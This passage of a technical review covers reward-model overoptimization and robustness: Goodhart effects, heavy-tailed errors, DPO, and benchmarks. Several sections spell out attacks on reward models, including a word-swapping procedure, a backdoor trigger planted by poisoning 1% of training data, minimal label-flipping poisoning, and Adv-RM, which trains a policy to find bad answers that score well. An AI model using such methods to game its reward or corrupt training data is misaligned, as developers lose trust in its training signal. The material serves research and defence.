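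Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart unavoidable because any inexact measure has it. Multiplying every score's distance from the average by 0.8 gives an accurate forecast, and the best-scoring answer is still the best bet. Under the formula, the gold reward always rises with the proxy reward, so regressional Goodhart of this sort can make the gains from optimization smaller than the proxy scores suggest, but it can't make optimization harmful. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between that line's slope and α as the loss to noise.

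The measured gold reward does fall, however, and they attribute most of the fall, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the answers out of the range where the proxy and the truth were related. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to wind speed, which changes with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. The 500-word answers in the earlier straight-line example are a case of it, because the reward model had only seen lengths at which longer was better. The fall in β with proxy size would then mean that larger reward models extrapolate better, though this is an interpretation, not a separate measurement.

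Causal Goodhart arises when the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, a teacher who raises a pupil's grades by hand changes the measure without teaching the pupil anything. Length bias in a reward model can work the same way, since adding words doesn't add information. Gao and colleagues expected causal and regressional Goodhart to look the same in their data, so their curves can't be used to separate the two.

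Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. The usual example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In reward modeling, the agent would be a policy that deliberately manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to do this, but they cautioned that their scaling laws might break down once it happened. This warning matters more now that policies have begun to model their graders.

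### Errors with heavy tails

The variance formula assumes normally distributed noise, in which very large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether extreme optimization of a measure is useless or harmful depends on how quickly the probability of errors falls as they get larger.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied the idea to the KL penalty. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. When a reward model's scores on the SFT model's answers have such a tail, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the SFT model.

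The proof constructs one by choosing a high threshold t and changing the policy so that it gives answers scoring above t with probability c/t, leaving everything else in proportion. Those answers add at least about c to the average score, because c/t × t = c. If the SFT model gave them with probability p(t), the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × log[(c/t)/p(t)]. For c = 10, the divergence depends on the tail as follows.

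| Threshold t | Share of answers above t in the new policy | KL cost if p(t) = 1/t³ | KL cost if p(t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

Under the heavy tail in the third column, the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model shrinks toward zero as the policy aims for rarer and more extreme answers, so a KL penalty barely discourages them. Under the light tail in the last column, the divergence never drops much below 10 nats. If true quality has a light tail, a policy with near-zero divergence must be about as good as the SFT model, so the whole gain in score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

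They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises quality without bound. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so they attribute the measured falls in quality to errors that depend on quality. In an example from their paper, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exactly right except for answers with quality between −1 and 1, where it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, but almost all the answers with very high scores come from this middle range and have a large positive error, so selecting ever higher scores brings the expected quality back to 0.

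To test whether reward scores have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, one of 1.4 billion parameters and one of 7 billion, and 16,000 answers from a chat model with the larger one. The scores of the chat model's answers were close to normal, and so were the smaller model's scores for random text. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random text were heavy-tailed. They then searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by 0.02, which isn't worthwhile under any sensible KL penalty. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, however, and a better one could find higher scores.

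Even where heavy tails exist, training may not find the policies in the proof, which are only one family of high-scoring policies. A developer can also rule them out by capping the reward or change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio, whereas KL divergence averages its logarithm. It therefore penalizes a policy much more for turning a very rare answer into a fairly rare one. In the table's third column, the Rényi divergence of order 2 would be about 11.5 nats at the first threshold and 16.1 at the second, so it grows while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. The proof that this penalty prevents unlimited inflation of the score covers tails that fall off at least as fast as a stretched exponential, which excludes power laws like 1/t³.

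### Retraining the reward model along the way

Since the fall comes largely from unfamiliar answers, developers often collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, train a new reward model and continue. The law for reinforcement learning gives a prediction of how much this helps. Gao and colleagues assumed that α and β stay the same for every new reward model and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. If k rounds cover a total distance d, each covers d/k and contributes

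(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)).

Adding up the k rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

so retraining adds βd log k. The part of the formula with α is unchanged, which means that fresh data does nothing about loss to noise. With α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and d = 4.48, the peak for a single round, four rounds would raise the gold reward from 0.90 to 2.14.

The formula can't hold for large k. It puts the peak at k times the distance for one round, with k times the gold reward, so a hundred rounds would allow a hundred times the gain. Gao and colleagues said that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds, but they did not test it.

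The nearest test is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). They ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 million and 160 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the gold model labeled new answers to 1,000 prompts. After one round, the gold reward fell below the SFT model's level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed above that level even past 200 nats, if each round restarted from the SFT model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

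Training each new reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far worked best, no doubt partly because it had more data. Training only on the newest comparisons still clearly beat a single round. Continuing from the latest policy, as the prediction assumes, went badly. Once a policy had overoptimized, later rounds with better reward models failed to repair it, and its average gold reward was at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers having lost their variety. In these experiments, fresh comparisons helped by giving a restarted policy a better reward model, which isn't the process that βd log k describes.

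### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons directly. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It uses the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ has a known form, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π_SFT(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)],

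plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels in comparisons. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy until its own probability ratios predict the human choices. The policy then contains its reward model, so one might expect nothing left to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found the familiar rise and fall in quality as KL divergence grew. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two of its variants, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. Many runs with a weak penalty performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

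The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so the data support the general shape more than either formula. The 1-billion-parameter models began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter ones held up better. In DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model, so this result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' findings that larger reward models help and policy size hardly matters.

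Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which doesn't determine how the policy behaves on most answers. Suppose one labeler prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared answer C with either. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy has raised or lowered the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. The loss can therefore be equally low whether the policy splits its probability evenly between A and B or gives nearly all of it to C. In a small artificial task with a single labeled pair, all three methods moved a substantial share of probability to sequences that were not in the data. In these methods, the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers enter the policy directly, without a search to find them.

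### How far to optimize for a given amount of data

Gao and colleagues could describe how α and β change with the size of the reward model, but the effect of the amount of data was less regular. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a formula. If K is the largest KL divergence that a developer allows and M is the number of comparisons, they find that the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

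√min(log M, K).

The derivation treats optimization as picking from a pool of answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The starting policy picks without regard to reward. A general inequality from information theory limits the gain in gold reward of any policy within K nats of the starting policy, in KL divergence, to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This is linear in d = √KL, which explains why d is a natural measure of distance.

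The amount of comparison data sets a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and if a share p of them are suitable for a given prompt, the developer has information about roughly 2pM candidates. The expected reward of the best of that many draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). With p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, the logarithm is 7.6, so allowing more than 7.6 nats of KL divergence can't raise the ceiling of 3.9σ. Ten times as much data raises it to 4.5σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the allowed KL divergence should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller allowance leaves information unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

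To test the dependence on M, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

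A straight line in log M explained 99.0% of the variance, too close to the √log M fit to tell the two apart. For the larger proxies, √log M fit better by a statistically significant margin. When Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise, which reversed a third of the labels, log M fit very slightly better for the smallest proxy. The experiments establish that returns to data diminish steeply (going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%), but they are less decisive about the exact curve.

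The theory assumes independent rewards, so comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third, whereas a real reward model generalizes to similar answers, rightly or wrongly. The bound also levels off where measured gold reward declines, so it limits how much a developer can gain but doesn't predict how much over-optimization would lose. Aouad and colleagues used no human preferences and trained no policies. Besides best-of-n sampling, they tested an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights the 8,192 sampled answers to each prompt. Reweighting can't move a policy further than log 8,192, or about 9 nats, but the policies that Wolf and colleagues trained moved more than 200 nats.

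## Can small changes of wording reverse a reward model's ranking, and do benchmarks notice?

Small changes of wording can reverse a reward model's ranking, and ordinary accuracy tests mostly miss this. Sometimes a reward model ignores a word that changes the prompt's meaning and ranks a wrong answer first. It can also reverse a correct ranking when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. Both failures can occur without the long or oddly formatted answers that optimization produces.

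### Similar prompts with different answers

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called Contrast Instructions. Each item pairs two similar-looking prompts that have different correct answers. In one item, the first prompt asks for the three primary colors in subtractive color models, which describe inks and paints, and the answer is cyan, magenta and yellow. The second asks about additive color models, which describe light, and the answer is red, green and blue.

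They assembled such items automatically from four datasets of human preferences, covering questions from Stack Exchange, translation, summarization and paraphrasing. They measured how similar two prompts were with a model that turns sentences into vectors, and kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, which are close in wording but not equivalent.

Write x_A and x_B for the two prompts, and y_A and y_B for the answers that people preferred to each. Response consistency fixes the prompt and compares the answers:

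C_res = share of items with r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_A, y_B).

Instruction consistency fixes the answer and compares the prompts:

C_ins = share of items with r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_B, y_A).

Reward models built on the language model LLaMA-7B averaged 53.6% on C_res and 49.4% on C_ins, where guessing gives 50% on both. The same models ranked 75.6% of ordinary test pairs correctly. Three of the researchers answered 100 of the items without looking anything up, and their majority vote scored 82.8% on C_res and 81.7% on C_ins.

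A C_ins of about 50% is roughly what one should expect, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare. Such a result doesn't show that the model misranks answers.

Low C_res scores are harder to excuse, because C_res compares two answers to the same prompt, as training does. A scorer that ignored the prompt would get about 50%, since it would pick the same answer for both prompts. It could still do well on ordinary comparisons, in which both answers address the same question and one is better written. The reward models apparently learned more about what good answers look like in general than about whether an answer fits its prompt. Their training data rarely pairs a prompt with a good answer to another question, so it did little to teach them to check for fit.

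### Remedies for inconsistent scores

Shen and colleagues proposed two lightweight remedies. One of them, ConvexDA, changes the training data. For each comparison, a program writes five versions of the answers with some words replaced by synonyms and turns each version into a vector. It compresses the vectors to two dimensions and finds their convex hull, the smallest polygon without dents that contains all the points. A version at a corner of the polygon replaces the original comparison, so the dataset becomes more varied but no larger. Shen and colleagues say that this adds no training overhead, but in their own timings on the translation data, training with ConvexDA took 1.8 times as long as standard training.

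RewardFusion leaves the model alone and changes how it is used. Given an answer to score, the method looks up training examples with a cosine similarity above 0.95 and averages their scores with the answer's own, weighting each by its similarity s:

r_fusion = Σ s × r / Σ s.

If an answer scores 5 and its only close match has a similarity of 0.96 and a score of 2, the adjusted score is (5 + 0.96 × 2) / 1.96, or about 3.5. An answer unlike anything in the training data has no close match and keeps its original score, so RewardFusion can't help where the model extrapolates furthest.

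They also added contrast items, built from the training data, to the reward model's training. They call the resulting gains unfair because these items have the same format as the test.

| | C_res | C_ins | Accuracy on ordinary test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| With ConvexDA and RewardFusion | 57.3% | 54.1% | 76.2% |
| Trained on contrast items as well | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |
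| People without tools | 82.8% | 81.7% | |
| People with search engines and translators | 96.3% | 96.1% | |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 96.0% | |

Even the reward model trained on contrast items did far worse than people. Contrast training raised consistency by 10.6 and 13.5 points but ordinary accuracy by only one point, so a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would see little difference between the reward models trained with and without contrast items.

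ConvexDA and RewardFusion did bring the scores closer to human ratings. On two datasets where people had rated several answers to each prompt, the rank correlation between scores and ratings rose from 0.46 to 0.60 on one and from 0.36 to 0.42 on the other.

### Whether consistency reaches the policy

To find out whether consistency matters for RLHF, Shen and colleagues trained two LLaMA-7B policies on Stack Exchange questions, one with the standard reward model and the other with an improved one. The main text of their 2023 preprint describes the improved model as trained on contrast items, but Appendix C describes one that used ConvexDA. In the published version, Appendix C matches the main text. The experiment therefore tests contrast training, and whether ConvexDA or RewardFusion improves a policy remains unknown.

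The policy trained with the more consistent reward model did better on MT-Bench, a set of difficult questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. It scored 3.89 on single questions, compared with 3.44 for the standard policy, and 3.18 on conversations with follow-up questions, compared with 2.39. On 500 unseen questions, human raters preferred the new policy's answer 42.2% of the time and the standard policy's 31.1%, and were undecided otherwise. A second panel of three raters reached similar figures.

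The raters also graded separate qualities, with "yes" counted as 100%, "partly" or "unsure" as 50% and "no" as 0%. Usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, a statistically significant gain. Factuality changed little, from 49.1% to 50.0%. Relevance didn't improve (92.4% and 92.2%), even though the contrast items test whether an answer fits its question, because both policies almost always stayed on topic and left little room for a gain.

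The evidence that consistency caused the gain is suggestive at best. The improved reward model also had more training examples, and Shen and colleagues report no control trained on an equal number of additional ordinary comparisons. They ran the experiment with only one small language model on one kind of question.

### Attacking a ranking word by word

An attacker can search for harmful rewordings even without seeing inside the reward model. Shen and colleagues wrote a simple procedure for this, the Vanilla Attack, which starts from an answer that people preferred and one that they rejected.

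1. Score both answers.
2. Make a small word-level change to each, such as swapping in a synonym.
3. Keep the change to the preferred answer if it lowered the score, and keep the change to the rejected answer if it raised the score.
4. Stop if the altered rejected answer now scores higher than the altered preferred one.
5. Otherwise go back to step 2, and give up after as many rounds as the longer answer has words.

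They also ran five published attacks on text classifiers. VIPER replaces characters with ones that look alike, and DeepWordBug introduces small misspellings. The other three replace words. PWWS and TextFooler start with the words that most affect the model's output, while the Genetic Attack produces successive generations of reworded texts and keeps the most damaging.

All six attacks reduced accuracy on all four datasets, and accuracy kept falling as the changes accumulated. Larger reward models were more robust, with LLaMA-7B first, followed by models of 6 billion, 1.5 billion and 0.1 billion parameters, but the attacks affected every model. Gao and colleagues similarly found that policies lose less quality when optimized against larger reward models.

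Shen and colleagues report no human check that the preferred answer was still better after the attack. Replacing one word with a synonym rarely changes which answer is better, but a long series of replacements may. Some of the measured loss of accuracy could therefore come from real changes in answer quality, especially after many rounds.

### Planting the error in the training data

An attacker with access to the training data can create a weak spot instead of searching for one. Shen and colleagues tested backdoors, hidden rules that make a model misbehave when a particular phrase appears. They altered 1% of the training examples by putting a trigger in front of an answer and labeling that answer as preferred. The trigger was either "GOOD!" or "THAT IS A GOOD QUESTION!".

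At test time they added the trigger to answers that people had rejected. Averaged over the four datasets, the poisoned reward models then scored the rejected answer above the preferred one 85.5% to 89.7% of the time. The unpoisoned models misranked about a quarter of ordinary pairs (30% for the smallest model), so the trigger roughly tripled the error rate. The word trigger and the sentence trigger worked almost equally well, and the 7-billion-parameter model was as vulnerable as the 0.1-billion-parameter one.

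Accuracy on clean pairs fell by about two points for the small model. For LLaMA-7B, it fell by 0.7 points with the one-word trigger and by a published average of 0.1 points with the sentence trigger. The 0.1 average includes an accuracy of 88.7% on one dataset, which is probably a misprint because the unpoisoned model reached only 83.5% there. On the other three datasets, the sentence trigger lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on average. Drops of this size are hard to distinguish from the normal variation between training runs, so an accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

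A hired annotator already has a legitimate way to influence the data, though Shen and colleagues doubted that poisoning attacks were practical because developers select and guard their data carefully. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider an annotator who can only choose which answer to mark as better and cannot edit the prompts or answers. They cite earlier experiments that found RLHF vulnerable to this kind of attack and existing defenses of limited use. They worked out the smallest number of false labels needed to give a reward model the scores an attacker wants.

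In their basic analysis, a fixed language model turns each answer into n numbers, and the reward model's score is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts only the weights. For comparison i, let Δᵢ be the numbers for one answer minus the numbers for the other, and let wᵢ be 1 if the label favors the first answer and 0 otherwise. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero shows that the labels affect the trained weights only through the sum

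w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_NΔ_N,

where N is the number of comparisons. Any two sets of labels that give the same sum produce the same reward model.

The attacker can therefore replace many flips with a few that have the same effect. Suppose n = 1 and the single number is an answer's length in hundreds of words. Four flips against the longer answer, in pairs whose lengths differ by 100 words, lower the sum by 4. One such flip in a pair whose lengths differ by 400 words also lowers it by 4, which gives an identical reward model with a quarter of the false labels.

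When each answer is represented by more numbers, finding the smallest set of flips becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve. The attacker chooses N labels, one per comparison, and has to satisfy only n equations, one per number in the representation. LLaMA-7B represents an answer with 4,096 numbers, so a dataset of 100,000 comparisons leaves the attacker a great deal of freedom. In experiments, Kusaka and colleagues applied their method to the output of existing attacks and greatly reduced the number of flips, especially when n was small compared with N. They also prove that adding features to a fixed representation never reduces the number of flips needed.

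These results make the idealized assumptions that the attacker can set the probability of each label to any value, as if many people had labeled every pair, and that the developer's training finds the exact minimum of the average loss. Developers also usually train the whole network. The attacker may then, in theory, need to change the labels even less, but the attack's success depends on which of several equally good solutions training reaches.

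### Rewording a standard benchmark

Developers compare reward models mainly by their scores on public benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024), the first to become widely used, contains 2,985 prompts about chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer. The score reflects how often a reward model ranks the better answer higher. Leading models soon exceeded 95%.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some changes follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate natural noise, such as typing errors or a paraphrase by a language model. The rest target code, mathematics or safety. They tested ten leading models, of which seven were scalar reward models with about 3 to 27 billion parameters and three were language models trained to name the better of two answers.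 The table gives the accuracy of four of these models before and after six of the changes.

| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Reward 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B (names the better answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of every text | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 79% → 77% | 95% → 95% |
| Paraphrase of prompt and answers | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
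| Letters replaced by identical-looking ones from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 83% → 63% | 92% → 59% |
| The better answer quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 92% → 83% | 79% → 64% | 95% → 81% |
| Final answers to mathematics problems swap formats | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
| Comment "bad" on each line of correct code, "good" on each line of faulty code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |

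(The starting figures are lower than some published RewardBench scores because Wu and colleagues average over items differently, and each change applies to a different part of the benchmark.)

The paraphrases are the most worrying because reward models routinely receive paraphrased text. On code, the false comments did the most damage, and eight of the ten models fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Adding "bad" to every line of both programs had little effect on most models, so the drop came from the contrast between the comments, which evidently influenced the models more than the code itself did.

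The mathematics result shows a flaw in RewardBench as well as in the models. In every mathematics item, the correct answer puts the final result in a LaTeX box and the wrong answer puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model can therefore score well partly by recognizing the format, the same kind of shortcut it picks up from its training data. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, accuracy fell by as much as 23 points.

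Some changes are less fair as tests of robustness. One encodes the prompt with a cipher that shifts each letter two places along the alphabet. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 92% to 19%, but a model that can't decode the prompt lacks a skill rather than being distracted by wording. Wu and colleagues' example prompt also describes this cipher as a shift of 13 places, so the instructions may have misled the models. They caution that paraphrases and simulated noise aren't strictly guaranteed to preserve meaning.

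The scalar reward model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes, so RewardBench can mislead a developer about which model is best as well as about how good it is. Wu and colleagues designed the changes by hand without targeting any particular model, and they expect a search aimed at one model to do more damage. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same test to compare training methods for reward models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

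### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a reward model less sensitive to wording. They used a dataset in which people had given each answer a numerical score s, had a language model paraphrase each answer y into ỹ, and trained the reward model to lower

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term trains the model to score accurately, and the second trains it to give both wordings the same score. With α = 10, a gap of 0.5 between the two scores adds 2.5 to the loss, as much as an error of about 1.6 in the score.

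| | Standard: original → reworded | With the paraphrase term: original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The paraphrase term roughly halved the losses on chat. It also helped against changes that look nothing like a paraphrase, with the average chat loss from all the other changes falling from 15.9 to 8.3 points. However, the model became less accurate on the original items in every category, and on safety it was worse than the standard model even after rewording. RewardBench alone would therefore score the more robust model lower than the standard one.

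The robust model nevertheless selected better answers. Wu and colleagues used both reward models for best-of-64 sampling and fine-tuned a policy on the selected answers. Llama-3-70B, as judge, preferred the robust model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. Among pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, the win rate was 52% to 58%, on samples of only 100 to 250 pairs. This is modest evidence that robustness to wording helps under light optimization. They ran no reinforcement learning and did not test whether scores on reWordBench predict results across many reward models.

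### A harder benchmark

RewardBench became a worse guide to RLHF results as scores on it rose. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that stronger reward models do not always yield better language models.

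*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are questions that people had asked a chatbot and that no earlier benchmark had used. In most categories the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The table includes the accuracy of the highest-scoring reward model the paper lists, Skywork-Reward-V2, which has 8 billion parameters.

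| Category | Prompts | What separates right from wrong answers | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Wrong answers contain factual errors | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Only the right answer obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Only the right answer reaches the correct result | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | The right answer refuses or complies as the request warrants | 96.7% |
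| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers are equally right | 81.2% |

The ties category tests whether a reward model scores equally good answers about equally and well above any wrong answer, which accuracy doesn't measure. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. Suppose they score between 2 and 8 and the best wrong answer scores 1. Every right answer outscores every wrong one, but the spread among right answers is 6, while the gap between the lowest right answer and the best wrong one is only 1. A policy trained on these scores would learn to name one color every time. The category's score therefore also depends on whether the gap exceeds the spread.

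Leading models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original RewardBench. Scores on the two benchmarks also agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained. The team suggests that developers may have tuned their models to the original. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested language-model judges on all of the new benchmark except the ties.

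RewardBench 2 still tests how well a reward model ranks fixed answers. It doesn't reword them, so a high score is weak evidence of robustness to wording. It also doesn't include answers found by searching against the reward model, and Zhang and colleagues showed that a model can top a leaderboard and still score gibberish highly.

### Whether benchmark scores predict the result of optimization

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in two uses, one of which is best-of-n sampling. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other benchmarks on mathematics, code, factual knowledge and instruction following. The average quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score, so the score is useful for choosing a reward model for best-of-n sampling. But picking the best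 of 16 ordinary answers is much like the benchmark's own task of picking the best of four, and it moves the answers less than two nats from the SFT model.

Reinforcement learning gave a weaker result. The researchers used PPO to train Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter policy, against 17 of the reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores generally gave worse policies. But reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all brought the policy to about the same level as DPO, so above a certain level a higher benchmark score did not predict a better policy.

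Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. All of them were built on a different model from the policy. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked badly with the Tulu 3 policy, even though Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same base model. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the gap, and other benchmarks had the same problem. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a top-ranked reward model to a model related to their policy, since the top-ranked model itself may not work.

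Even this experiment probably understates the problem. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best policy checkpoint from any stage of training, across several settings. This is a sensible way to compare the best each reward model can achieve, but it leaves out any later decline. Two reward models could tie even if the policy trained with one stayed near its peak and the policy trained with the other collapsed soon after.

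## Can a trained attacker find bad answers that score well?

Two research teams trained language models to find bad answers that score well, and succeeded against all five of the leading reward models they targeted. Some of these answers are readable but poor, and others are gibberish. Both teams used reinforcement learning, as RLHF does, but one changed the reward and the other changed the text that reached the reward model, so an ordinary training run may never produce the same answers.

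### Setting one reward model against another

The simplest attack is to train a policy on the target reward model's score for too long, but it works badly. Bukharin and colleagues tried it in a synthetic set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and to relabel a public set of comparisons, then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels. They trained a policy for 150 steps, three times the number that gave the best results. Many of its answers were still good, with quirks such as excessive formatting. Because good answers can also score highly, an attacker needs some sign that an answer is bad.

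Their attack, Adv-RM, gets that sign from a second reward model. Let r₁ be the target's score and r₂ the second model's score, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let T(x) be the target's average score for the SFT model's answers to prompt x. The attacking policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and receives the reward

r₁(x, y) − λ r₂(x, y) if r₁(x, y) > T(x), and

r₁(x, y) − C otherwise.

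The team set C to 25 and tried 8, 10 and 12 for λ. Their appendix lists C as −25, which would turn the penalty into a bonus, so the minus sign is probably a mistake. With λ = 10 and T(x) = 0, three hypothetical answers would earn the following rewards.

| Answer | r₁ | r₂ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fools only the target | 1 | −2 | 1 + 20 = 21 |
| Scores well with both models | 1 | 1 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
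| Scores badly with both models | −1 | −2 | −1 − 25 = −26 |

If the top line of the formula applied to every answer, the last answer in the table would earn −1 + 20 = 19, almost as much as the one that fools the target. The policy could then do well by writing answers that both models correctly score low. The large value of λ also matters, because with λ = 1 the answer that fools the target would earn only 3. An answer that scored 4 with the target and 1 with the second model would earn the same, and it is probably just a good answer.

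Training produces many answers, and a filter keeps the likely successes. To pass, an answer must score above T(x) on the target, and its r₁ − λr₂ must be more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the SFT model's answers. If r₁ − λr₂ is normally distributed, only about one SFT answer in 40 meets the second condition. The filter uses a very large disagreement between two reward models as a sign of a bad answer, without measuring quality directly. This sign is much more reliable for the attacker's answers than for ordinary ones.

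Each part of the method contributes to its success. In the synthetic set-up, the full attack succeeded on 93% of training prompts under the strict criterion, which counts only answers among the worst that the SFT model would give. The success rate fell to 73% without the filter, to 16% with equal weights on the two models, and to zero without the threshold T(x).

The standard criterion requires only that the target rank a worse answer above a better one. Bukharin and colleagues used both criteria to compare Adv-RM with four simpler attacks on 128 prompts.

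| Attack | Training prompts: standard | Training prompts: strict | Test prompts: standard | Test prompts: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained for too long | 8.3% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Answer borrowed from another prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer rewritten in another style, such as biblical prose | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Words replaced by synonyms (TextFooler) | 9.6% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
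| Adv-RM | 99.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

Synonym swaps succeeded fairly often under the standard criterion but never under the strict one. They leave an answer about as good as it was, so either version can score higher by chance. Answers borrowed from other questions never succeeded against the target. Shen and colleagues had found that reward models often fail to detect when an answer belongs to a different question, but they tested older models on questions that closely resembled each other.

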